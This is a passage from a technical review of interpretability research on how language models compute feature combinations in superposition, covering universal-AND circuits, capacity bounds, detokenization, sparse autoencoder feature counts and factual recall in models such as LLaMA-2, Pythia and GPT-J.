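Hänni and colleagues ask how many neurons a single MLP layer needs to make the AND of every pair of its input features linearly readable. They assume that each of the m input features is either present or absent, and that at most s are present at once. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, which requires 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

Their construction shares neurons between pairs:

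1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features. Each connection exists with probability p and has weight 1.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1, so that it is active only when at least two of its features are present.
3. To read the AND of features a and b, average the outputs of all neurons that are connected to both.

Suppose the layer has 10,000 neurons and p is 0.1. On average, 1,000 neurons read any given feature, 100 read both features in a given pair, 10 read all of a given three, and one reads all of a given four. The 100 neurons that read both a and b behave roughly as follows.

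| Features present | Output of the 100 neurons | Average |
|---|---|---|
| a | all 0 | 0 |
| a and b | all 1 | 1 |
| a, b and c | ninety 1s and ten 2s | 1.1 |
| a and c | ten 1s and ninety 0s | 0.1 |
| c and d | one 1 and ninety-nine 0s | 0.01 |

The error comes from neurons that also read another feature that is present. Each such feature adds an error of about p, so a smaller p makes the readout more accurate. But a pair shares only p²d of the layer's d neurons, and if p falls much below 1/√d, some pairs share none. The smallest error this construction can achieve is therefore about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

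The logarithms appear because the construction must work for every pair of features, including the worst case. Hänni and colleagues set p = log²m/√d, so that each pair shares about log⁴m neurons. Standard probability bounds then show that the overlaps between two, three or four features are all likely to stay close to their averages. For a fixed s, the error is at most of order log⁴m/√d. A width of order log⁸m/ε² keeps it below ε, and this width depends on the number of features, m, only through the logarithm.

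This guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸m is about 25 billion for a million features, using logarithms to base 2. With an error of 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons before any constant factors, more than the 500 billion needed for one neuron per pair. The construction is useful at ordinary sizes only if larger errors on a few unlucky combinations are acceptable.

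#### Inputs that already overlap

If the input features are themselves in superposition, each neuron has to read its features from overlapping directions. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* estimates when this fails. A neuron reads about pm features, and through each one, a feature that it should not read adds an error of about 1/√d with a random sign. These errors add up to about √(pm/d), which is small only while pm is less than d. With p near 1/√d, the layer can therefore handle about d^1.5 input features, so m features need about m^(2/3) neurons.

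For a million features, that is 10,000 neurons, ignoring logarithms. Hänni and colleagues give this rate in their abstract, but their theorem for a specially chosen encoding gives √m, or 1,000 neurons. Both figures are far smaller than the number of pairs, which is about 500 billion.

The limit also explains why layers can't keep combining every feature. If a layer starts with d features and computes all pairwise ANDs, it produces about d²/2 new ones, but the next layer can take in only about d^1.5. This bears on the dispute between Shah and Marks about what stops a model from computing XORs of XORs, because in this construction a layer could combine all the basic features, but the next could combine only some of the results. Errors also build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues insert correction layers that reduce the errors before the features are combined again.

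#### ANDs in an untrained layer

The proof by Hänni and colleagues that a wide random layer represents all pairwise ANDs also shows how to read them out. The AND of a and b is read by adding the outputs of neurons whose weights on a and b have the same sign and subtracting the outputs of the others. If only one of the two features is present, both groups respond equally on average and cancel. If both are present, weights of the same sign reinforce each other while weights of opposite sign partly cancel, so the two groups respond differently and their outputs no longer cancel.

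They suggest this may explain the XORs that probes found in LLaMA-2-13B. They also warn that a model may not use all the features found by sparse autoencoders, which learn a list of feature directions from a model's activations without labels.

### The circuit that training found

Constructions like these show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. *Compressed Computation* trained a layer of 1,000 neurons to make all pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs readable, with three inputs present at a time. The resulting circuit was dense, with every neuron reading every input. Each weight took one of two values, typically around 0.1 for three quarters of the connections and −0.25 for the rest. Even when the layer had as many neurons as there were pairs, training did not produce a separate neuron for each AND.

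For any two inputs a and b, the neurons fall into four classes. Class A has the positive weight on both inputs and class C the negative weight on both. Class B1 has the positive weight on a and the negative one on b, and class B2 the reverse. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs present, they respond like this:

| Inputs present | A | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
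| only a | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| only b | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These four columns are linearly independent, so some weighted sum of them produces any function of a and b:

- AND = 4A − 4B1 − 4B2 + 4C
- a = 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C
- XOR = (20/3)B1 + (20/3)B2 − (40/3)C

(The paper prints the formula for a with B1 and B2 swapped, which gives b instead.) Training rewarded only the ANDs, so XOR is readable here as a by-product.

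The vector of readout weights for XOR is about 2.4 times as long as the one for a. XOR also relies most on class C, which contains only one neuron in sixteen, so there are few neurons to average over. If every neuron had the same amount of independent noise, the XOR readout would be about 3.5 times as noisy as the readout for a.

This may explain why probes can find XORs and yet often work on new kinds of text. If b is absent from all the training texts, a and the XOR have the same value in every text, so a probe could learn either. Probe training usually penalises large weights, which favours a, and a still gives the right answer when b appears. However, a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights can favour the XOR for some mixtures of the two weight values.

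The dense circuit can be more accurate than the sparse construction because it averages over more neurons. In the paper's approximate analysis, the variance of its error grows as s²/d, compared with s/(√d·log²m) for the sparse one, so it has the advantage as long as s grows more slowly than √d/log²m. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were present, training began to produce cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs and multiplying by 0.4.

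When the first layer was random and frozen, the network learned a similar pattern of readout weights, and learning the first layer improved the loss only by a constant factor. The learned circuit is thus close to a tuned set of random features. This result is weak evidence about language models because the training task explicitly rewarded the network for computing every AND, whereas next-word prediction rewards a model only for the ANDs that improve its predictions.

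Whether a network learns to share neurons between features can depend on the loss it is trained with. Shi and colleagues discuss an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in which a network with 50 neurons was trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. With squared error, the network computed half of the features and not the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more, it used its neurons for all 100. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features. Language models are trained on a different loss, so neither result applies to them directly.

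### How many features a layer can hold

No layer of ordinary size can make every XOR of a large set of features readable. The correct answers form a table of +1s and −1s, with one row for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of n features and one column for each of the 2ⁿ subsets whose XOR a probe might read. A 2002 theorem by Jürgen Forster shows that the layer needs at least as many dimensions as the number of rows divided by the table's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the table, used as a matrix, can stretch a vector. For XORs that norm is 2^(n/2), so the layer needs at least 2^(n/2) dimensions, counting a probe's bias as one of them.

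With 25 features the minimum is 5,793 dimensions, more than the 5,120 in the residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B. If the readout must give the exact value rather than just fall on the correct side of a threshold, the minimum is 2ⁿ, which already exceeds 5,120 at 13 features. But 25 features have only 300 pairwise XORs, and 5,120 dimensions have room for 100 features plus all 4,950 of their pairwise XORs, each in its own perpendicular direction. The XORs found in LLaMA-2-13B were all of pairs, so this limit does not rule them out.

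#### When only a few features are present

Forster's bound assumes that any combination of features can occur. If only a few features occur together, a layer can store far more of them in superposition. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study a layer that stores m features with at most k present at once. They prove that order k²·log m dimensions are enough for linear probes to read every feature to within ε, and that nearly as many are necessary. Nonlinear methods of reading the features can work with order k·log(m/k) dimensions.

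If no two feature directions have a dot product larger than μ, then k features together change the value read for another by at most kμ. Setting μ = ε/k therefore keeps the error within ε. For m features, about 4·log m/μ² dimensions are enough for random directions to meet this condition. With a million features, five present at once and an error below 0.5, this is about 5,500 dimensions. Doubling the number of stored features adds only about 280 dimensions, but doubling the number present at once quadruples the total.

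Garg and colleagues also show that the direction along which a network writes a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction a probe uses to read it. To read one feature, the probe must not respond to the directions of the others. Removing the probe's direction from a vector may therefore leave most of the feature's own direction in place, which complicates deletion experiments.

Their guarantee covers every possible combination of k features, including the worst. Typical combinations need much less room. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show this for pairwise ANDs in *The Ball and the Box*. They store features along random directions and take the dot product of the stored vector with each direction, which is about 1 if the feature is present and about 0 if it is absent. To compute the AND of two features, they add the two dot products and apply a threshold between 1 and 2.

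When k features are present out of m = k⁴, reading every individual feature correctly requires about 18k·log k dimensions, and reading every pairwise AND requires about 50k·log k with the best single threshold for all of them. With 32 features present out of about a million, that is 2,000 dimensions for the features and 5,500 for all 550 billion ANDs. These formulas are exact only in the limit of large k, and Li and colleagues' finite-size version gives about 1,400 and 3,400 instead. LLaMA-2-13B's residual stream would therefore be about the right size for reading all the ANDs if its features behaved like random directions and its inputs like random combinations of features. If an adversary could choose which features are present, the number of dimensions needed would again grow with k².

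Errors in such a code come in bursts, because every AND that involves a given feature relies on the same reading of it. In one simulated setting with an astronomically large number of features, every answer was correct on all 4,096 random inputs, yet the expected number of errors per input was about 10¹⁹. Very rare inputs with enormous numbers of errors accounted for that entire expected value. The average number of errors can therefore be a poor guide to how such a code behaves on most inputs.

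### Storing, computing and choosing

A network can store far more features than it can compute. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features for a broad class of problems, whereas the number they can store grows exponentially with n. For 5,120 neurons, the limit on computing is around two million features, up to a constant factor.

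Their lower bound comes from counting the different weight settings a network needs. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any list of 1,000 ANDs, in any order, depending on its weights. A fixed set of 1,000 ANDs has 1,000! orderings, and each needs different weights. Distinguishing these orderings takes about 8,500 bits, so with one bit per weight, a single square weight matrix would need at least 93 neurons on each side. The proof holds for any activation function and any wiring, and a version of it allows for errors.

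The universal-AND circuit is consistent with this limit, even though it makes hundreds of billions of ANDs readable with comparatively few neurons, because the two results concern different tasks. Computing all pairs is one fixed function, so random wiring is enough and the weights don't have to encode which pairs matter. That information has to be stored only when a later layer uses a particular AND, in the weights that read it out. A model could therefore make a vast number of ANDs available with comparatively few neurons, but its number of parameters limits how many it can ever use. This fits the hypothesis well, though it applies as much to accidental combinations as to ones that training rewarded.

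By contrast, the calculation by Li and colleagues suggests there is little need to compute ANDs in advance. Their ANDs do not exist as separate features before the threshold units read them. As long as the basic features are stored, a later MLP layer can compute whichever ANDs it needs. Precomputing a combination helps mainly when the later step can only read linearly, or when too few layers remain to compute it.

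Attention is a step of this kind, because the score a query gives an earlier position is a dot product with that position's key, which is a linear function of the key for a given query. A query can score positions with both of two features higher by adding a reading of each feature. It can't select positions with exactly one of the two unless an earlier layer has computed that combination.

*Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* proposes universal keys, a form of speculative precomputation across positions. An earlier position would use a universal circuit to make every small Boolean function of its features readable, and a later query would select one, such as "feature 1 and feature 4 but not feature 9". Without such a circuit, the earlier position would have to guess which combinations later queries might need and compute each separately, because the causal mask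 fixes its key before those queries exist.

The proposal is theoretical, and its creators only speculate that real transformers use it. Key size also limits how many functions a query can choose among. Each attention head in LLaMA-2-13B has 128-dimensional keys, so a query can choose exactly among at most 128 linearly independent functions, and among more only with interference. Still, delaying the computation until the question arrives is harder here than in an MLP, because the network would have to move the features of every candidate position to the later position before determining which candidate matters.

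## What neurons and features in early layers respond to

In theory, a single layer can make many combinations of features readable with few neurons. Studies of language models show that early layers contain many combined features, especially for words and phrases that are split into several tokens. Speculative precomputation might produce these features, but so would ordinary assembly of tokens into words, which a model needs for nearly every prediction. The two explanations differ mainly in how often later computation uses the features, which is harder to measure than whether they are present.

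### Probes limited to a few neurons

An ordinary linear probe reads a whole vector, so it can show that a layer carries a feature but not which neurons are responsible. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited each probe to k neurons. If one neuron predicts a feature well, the layer may have a neuron dedicated to it. If one neuron predicts it poorly but three predict it well, several neurons probably share the feature. This limit also makes it harder for the probe to learn the task by itself.

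To choose the k neurons, they first kept those whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the feature. For small k, an optimisation algorithm then found the best subset of these. For larger k, they trained a probe on many neurons, dropped the ones with the smallest weights, and repeated this until k remained.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" probed the MLP neurons of seven open Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features in ten categories. The features included parts of speech, the programming language of a file, compound words, and the occupation of a person named in the text.

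Broad features of the context often seemed to have their own neurons, mostly in the middle layers. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model responds to the word "return" only in Go programs. Others respond to French. The models use these French neurons, since setting one to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the smallest model, though by only 0.2% in the largest, and hardly affected other languages. Early layers looked different, for example in how they responded to compound words.

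### "Social security" in three neurons

Pythia receives "social security" as two tokens, but the phrase means something different from the two words separately. At "security", an attention head can bring in the information that the previous word was "social". An MLP neuron can then compute the AND of the two words, much as in the universal-AND circuit, except that one input comes from an earlier position.

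Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 two-word compounds, using phrases that contain only one of the two words as counterexamples. Many single neurons distinguished a compound from its counterexamples almost perfectly, but on a much wider sample of text the same neurons also responded to a wide variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and the fragment "International Coven". The texts that activate this neuron most would not have revealed that variety, because 16 of the top 20 in a larger sample were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

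One such neuron is ambiguous, but several together can identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that all respond to "social security" and mostly ignore either word when it is paired with a different one. Each also responds to other phrases, sometimes more strongly. The invented numbers below show how adding the three activations resolves the ambiguity.

| Phrase | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
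|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| social media | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| national security | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| prime factors | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| church organ | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A threshold of 5 on the sum of neurons 1 and 2 picks out "social security", but no threshold on either neuron alone does. In the real model, the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination observed. Phrases suit this method because only one two-word sequence can end at a given position, so two of these features are never present at once to interfere with each other.

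The evidence that early layers do this on a large scale is less direct. A neuron that has to filter out most of its input needs large input weights and a strongly negative bias. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination far more often in about the first quarter of the layers than in later ones, in every model they examined. This matches what theory predicts for superposition, but it doesn't show how many features the layers hold.

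These neurons show that trained language models compute combinations in superposition, which the hypothesis requires for a large library. But the researchers chose the 21 compounds because each has its own meaning, and knowing that meaning helps a model predict the very next word. Small and large Pythia models also represented compound words with similar numbers of neurons. If even the smallest models devote capacity to these features, those features probably reduce the loss a good deal, which fits word assembly better than precomputation for rare questions. Probing for frequent pairs that don't form a unit, such as "organs in", would better test whether early layers combine words indiscriminately.

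### How word pieces come together

The same problem arises within words, because tokenizers split some words into several tokens. Detokenization is the idea that early layers undo this splitting. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to the discovery of neurons that responded to "Libertarian" when a model received it as "Libert" and "arian". According to *From Tokens to Words* (2024), MLP sublayers retrieve a representation of the whole word before it appears in the vector at the word's last token.

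Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the process in Llama-2-7B, a smaller relative of the model Marks studied. They took 8,933 English words that the model normally receives as single tokens and split each in two. Near the end of the network, they compared the vector at the second piece with the vector for the intact word. For "po" and "or", the cosine similarity to "poor" was 0.91, so the model had largely recovered the word. For "err" and "or", the similarity to "error" was only 0.48. When similarity was in the highest fifth, the model's top prediction for the next token matched the one for the intact word in 78% of cases, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

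They then copied parts of a successful run into a failed one. "Poor" and "error" end in the same piece, "or", so any difference there must come from the earlier piece through attention. Across 6,409 such pairs, copying the second layer's attention output moved the result 53% of the way towards the other word. In pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying that attention output moved the result only 1% of the way, while copying the same layer's MLP output moved it 53%. Attention therefore brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current one. The same split between attention and MLP appeared in twelve models from eight families, within the first 6% to 30% of the layers.

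The attention output mattered much less for ordinary word pairs than for split words. Under a measure that suits both cases, copying it between sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words. This is mild evidence against the idea that early layers combine all neighbouring words alike. However, the measure is based on the vector near the end of the network, so it would miss the unused combinations that the hypothesis predicts.

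### Stages of inference

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) propose four stages for transformer language models, starting with word assembly. They warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that the stages describe averages over many tokens.

| Stage | Location | Proposed work |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combine nearby tokens into words and names |
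| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Build more abstract features from the context |
| Prediction ensembling | After the middle | Turn features into likely next tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Suppress unlikely tokens and remove features that only add noise |

The proposal grew out of two experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia models. Lad and colleagues either deleted a single layer, so that the residual stream bypassed it unchanged, or swapped two adjacent layers. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy, and swapping middle layers did less damage than deleting them. Deleting or swapping the first layer, however, ruined the predictions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that only the very first layer was crucial in this sense.

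A layer may be easy to remove because it holds a library of features that most texts don't need, or because other layers do similar work. Lad and colleagues favour redundancy as an explanation. These results are averaged over a million tokens, so they can't be used to distinguish between the two. Deleting a layer of rarely needed features should do severe damage on a few tokens and almost none elsewhere, whereas redundancy would protect the predictions more evenly. The importance of the first layer isn't evidence for a library either, because every later layer depends on the first layer's output whether or not it computes anything speculative.

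The feature-engineering stage comes closest to the hypothesis. Lad and colleagues suggest that these layers construct features that "could be useful" for predicting the next token or later ones, and that the features are at first "produced, rather than consumed". They note that probes for many properties improve rapidly in this part of the network, while the predicted next token hardly changes. They tracked the prediction with the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer's vector.

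This shows that models compute features before they reach a prediction, but not that they compute more than they need. In the Lindqvist question, a network that computed only what it needed, Bergen's country, would show the same delay before it predicted "Norway".

The XOR results come from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, about 35% of the way through the network. That is later than word assembly in the twelve models that Busigin and Pinter studied, so the XOR of "Alice" and "not" may have arisen at the stage when the model was building features of the sentence.

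### What later layers and positions take up

Skipping layers can also show which layers produce the information that later positions need. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems, skipped one layer at every position up to a chosen point, and measured how much the computation at later positions changed. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed it considerably, but skipping one in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the top. The second half still mattered for predicting the current token.

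A paragraph's vectors seem to contribute to later answers mostly through the first half of the network. Those layers would then have to do most of the preparation for later questions, and they also run before later layers have computed what information is needed, which connects the two versions of the hypothesis. However, Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest effect across positions and prompts, so their result shows that later positions use some of what the early layers compute, but not what share.

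*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division in multiple-choice questions, where models identify the possible options in the first half of their layers and settle on an answer in the second. This resembles building a library of features and then selecting from it, except that the prompt lists the options, so the early layers don't have to predict which ones might matter.

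Extra depth doesn't seem to change the pattern much. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps between a shallow and a deep model and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that neither harder tasks nor training for long reasoning made models use significantly more of their depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the part of the loss due to limited depth falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Larger models may therefore mostly spread similar work over more layers, and "early" is better understood as a fraction of the network than as a layer number.

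How important a layer seems also depends on the test. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), removing shallow layers did the most harm when the test measured retrieval or the likelihood of given text, while middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and generating answers. So a feature that looks unused under one test may well matter under another.

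### Counting the features that affect the output

Researchers often strengthen or delete single features to learn how many of a layer's features matter, which deleting the whole layer can't show. They first find the features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each of the layer's vectors as a sum of a few features from its learned list.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, examined 100 features from each layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the network, the typical feature closely matched the tokens that activated it, but strengthening it hardly made the model more likely to produce those tokens. In the last third, the pattern reversed. About 60% of all the features scored below 0.01 on their measure of influence, where a score near 1 means the feature almost determines the next token. A low-scoring feature can still affect the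 output by changing what later layers compute.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of effect for features that respond to a single word. Deleting these features significantly reduced the model's tendency to predict that word in 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of model and autoencoder. In Gemma 2 2B, with one type of autoencoder, the direct effect was about 13 times larger in the last quarter of the layers than in the first. Deleting early features caused about seven times as much total disruption in subsequent layers as deleting late ones, though part of this may be because early features have more layers after them. A small direct effect is therefore poor evidence that an early feature is unused.

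Only one study gives something like the count the hypothesis requires, and it examined a middle layer. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) applied autoencoders of increasing size to layer 12 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B. It estimated each feature's influence from gradients and counted those whose influence exceeded a fixed threshold.

| Size of the feature list | Features that respond to some text | Features above the threshold |
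|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 15,973 | 328 |
| 1,048,576 | 249,566 | 1,427 |

In the larger list, only 0.6% of the active features passed the threshold, but the percentages have no meaning in themselves because Sarkar and Deka set the threshold so that exactly 2% of the smaller list would pass. The informative result is that the larger list had almost sixteen times as many active features but only about four times as many influential ones. When they set a separate 2% threshold for each layer, it was 20 times higher in layer 1 than in layer 23. With a single threshold, layer 1 would have at least as many influential features as layer 23, so these data don't suggest that early layers have unusually many unused features.

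Scoring each feature by its average effect over 200 prompts also hides the difference between a library of features that each matter on a few prompts and a set of useless features. A feature with an effect of 1 on one prompt and 0 on the rest scores 0.005, the same as a feature with an effect of 0.005 on every prompt. Longer lists of features tend to split common features into rarer ones, which lowers their averages even if each is decisive when it appears.

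A better measure would consider only the texts in which a feature is active. On the word-assembly account, deleting the "social security" feature should affect the prediction nearly every time the phrase occurs. Deleting a speculative feature should usually have no effect and occasionally have a large one, perhaps only at a later position. Measuring the spread of effects, not just the average, could distinguish the two accounts.

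Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, come closer to a count for individual texts. They compared an ordinary autoencoder, which learns to reproduce a layer's vectors, with one that learns to preserve the model's output and the vectors in later layers. At layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, the ordinary one needed an average of 69.4 active features per token. The other needed 36.8 and preserved the predictions slightly better. Results at layer 2 were qualitatively similar. Roughly half of the active features may therefore describe parts of the vectors that ordinary predictions don't need. Some of these features could be computed in advance for possible later questions, but they could equally be side effects. The second autoencoder might also have merged several used features into one.

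Counts like these depend on the autoencoder as well as the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each autoencoder learned 131,000 features for one sublayer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were the same. The learned features are useful descriptions of a layer's activity, but counting them doesn't tell us how many features the model has.

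### Features in untrained transformers

Some features might appear even if the transformer had learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on ordinary Pythia models and on versions with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and they tested how well the explanation identified the tokens that activated the feature. Many features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones, especially in the larger models. When the researchers instead gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

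Each token keeps its own input vector, as in the shuffled LLaMA network, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the token "Bergen", and "responds to Bergen" is a good explanation of that feature. Cho and colleagues found that 91% of GPT-2 Small's single-word features were in its first layer, where a trained network has done little processing of its input. Interpretable features in the first layers are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to prepare features in advance.

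The trained and random networks differed more clearly in how many distinct tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they become more abstract, while features in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer. Heap and colleagues accept that trained models contain learned features, and object only to treating a high average explanation score as proof of them.

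In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained transformer and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Autoencoders whose feature directions had to stay close to random ones scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and matched them on a test of targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72). A successful edit therefore shows that a direction affects the output, but not that it is one of the model's own features. In artificial data with 3,200 known features of varying frequency, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all among the most frequent. These methods are most likely to miss rare features, which a broad library would contain in large numbers.

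In the shuffled LLaMA network, probes could read single tokens but not their XOR. Combinations such as "social security" are therefore more informative about early layers than single words are. Running the compound-word probes on a Pythia model with random weights would test whether their results also depend on training.

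## Facts retrieved about a person or place before the question is asked

After the early layers combine the tokens of a name, the model can retrieve what it has learned about that person, place or company. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the name comes before the relation "is owned by", which specifies the fact needed. The causal mask prevents the vector at "Music" from depending on those later words. If that vector already contains "Apple" along with other facts about the company, the model retrieved them without using the relation. Factual recall is therefore a central case for the position version of the hypothesis.

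### Three steps from a name to an answer

Geva and colleagues traced recall in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). They used 1,209 queries for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J, and kept only queries that the model answered correctly.

They first looked for the layers where the final position takes in each part of the prompt. They blocked its attention to some of the tokens over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. The final position therefore takes in the relation before the name.

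To find out what the name's vector contains by then, they applied the logit lens to the last token of the name and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. The attributes rate is the share of these tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. It rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Averaging the input embeddings of a name's tokens gave a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, and using the best single token in each name gave an average of 19.3% and 28.6%. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top tokens in GPT-J included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired".

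Geva and colleagues call this process subject enrichment, and the MLP sublayers do most of it. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP sublayers at the name cut the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88%, while switching off attention sublayers cut it by less than 30%.

In the last step, attention extracts the answer. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, the eventual answer was the top token in at least one attention sublayer's update to the final position. The same was true of MLP sublayers for 31.3%. Replacing the name's vectors with versions from early layers reduced the extraction rate by up to half, which shows that extraction depends on enrichment.

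The attributes rate is only a loose measure of the feature library. It counts related words instead of facts, and the logit lens decodes a vector as a prediction of the next token. GPT-2's top tokens for "Iron Man" include "3" and "2", which would complete the sequels' titles, so some of the measured enrichment may be ordinary next-word prediction. The 50 top-ranked tokens also miss facts that the model later uses. The answers that attention extracted had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the name's own vector.

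### Heads that extract facts whatever the question

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that the model's selection of one fact from the many it prepares is less clean than the three steps suggest. They studied Pythia-2.8b on 106 prompts covering ten relations, and measured how much each attention head directly raises the score of each possible answer. They also split each head's contribution into the part read from the name and the part read from the relation.

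Some attention heads, called subject heads, get at least ten times as much of their contribution from the name as from the relation. They extract the same attributes whichever relation the prompt states. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still substantially raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads draw mainly on the relation and raise the scores of many countries, whoever the person is. Other heads combine both functions, and the MLP sublayers at the final position also promote typical answers to the relation. The right answer gets the highest score because both kinds of contribution support it.

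Some of the model's high-scoring wrong answers match only part of the prompt. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", the three highest-scoring tokens are "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome". Albania is a country with no connection to the Colosseum, and Rome is connected to it but is not a country. For a prompt about the university where Alan Turing was a professor, "Bletchley Park" ranks 30th in the vocabulary.

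So the model keeps supplying unrequested facts even after the question is known. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the small amounts of support this gives to wrong answers do little harm as long as the right one ends up well ahead. However, their threshold of ten is somewhat arbitrary, and the relation can still influence a subject head indirectly by changing where it attends.

A classification experiment in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) is consistent with this picture. Probes were trained to identify which of five relations a text expresses from what the attention heads add just before the answer. They were right about 90% of the time when given the heads' full contributions, but only about 60% to 65% of the time when given just the part that comes from the subject's last token. Guessing would give 20%. The part fetched from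 the subject therefore contains much less information about the question than everything the heads fetch together. Even the 60% may overstate how selectively the heads fetch information from the subject, because different relations tend to have different kinds of subjects.

### Which facts are easy to read from a name

A broad library need not contain everything the model knows. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested which facts the model can get from a name's vector by a simple linear step. Let s be the vector at the last token of the name in some intermediate layer, and o the final-layer vector from which the model predicts its answer. For each relation, they approximated the computation from s to o by

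o ≈ βWs + b

This is a linear relational embedding. The matrix W describes how o responds to small changes in s, averaged over eight example names, and b is a constant vector for the relation. The scalar β is needed because W tends to underestimate how much o changes. An embedding is faithful to the extent that it gives the same answer as the full model on new names.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations in GPT-J and found embeddings that worked for most of the subjects in 48% of them. Replacing s with the name's input embedding worked much worse, so the early layers have to enrich the name first. The readable information also affects the output. Inverting the formula gives a change to s that should produce a different answer, such as "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. Across relations, these edits tended to succeed where the embedding was faithful.

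No linear method matched GPT-J's answers about companies' chief executives more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. The vector for a company's name may hold this fact in a form that a linear map can't read, or the model may look up the executive only when asked.

A fact can also be decoded at a name even when the model doesn't output it. Hernandez and colleagues stated twice in a prompt that the capital of England is Oslo, then had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. Over 11,891 such prompts, the model's top answer was true only 2% of the time, while the linear embedding, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave the true answer 54% of the time. But in this example the words "capital city of" come before "England", so the model could have retrieved the capital in response to those words.

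The main experiment has a similar weakness as evidence that facts are retrieved before the question is known. Its prompts first list other examples of the same relation, such as athletes and their sports, so the vector at the tested name can reflect which question is coming.

#### Reading a name without a relation

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, removed that hint. Their entity lens places a name at the start of the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and reads its vector about halfway through OLMo-3-7B. It adapts the Jacobian lens, a more general tool for reading what a model is poised to say. In its simpler form, the entity lens is

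EL(e) = mean over i of J(i)·s(e)

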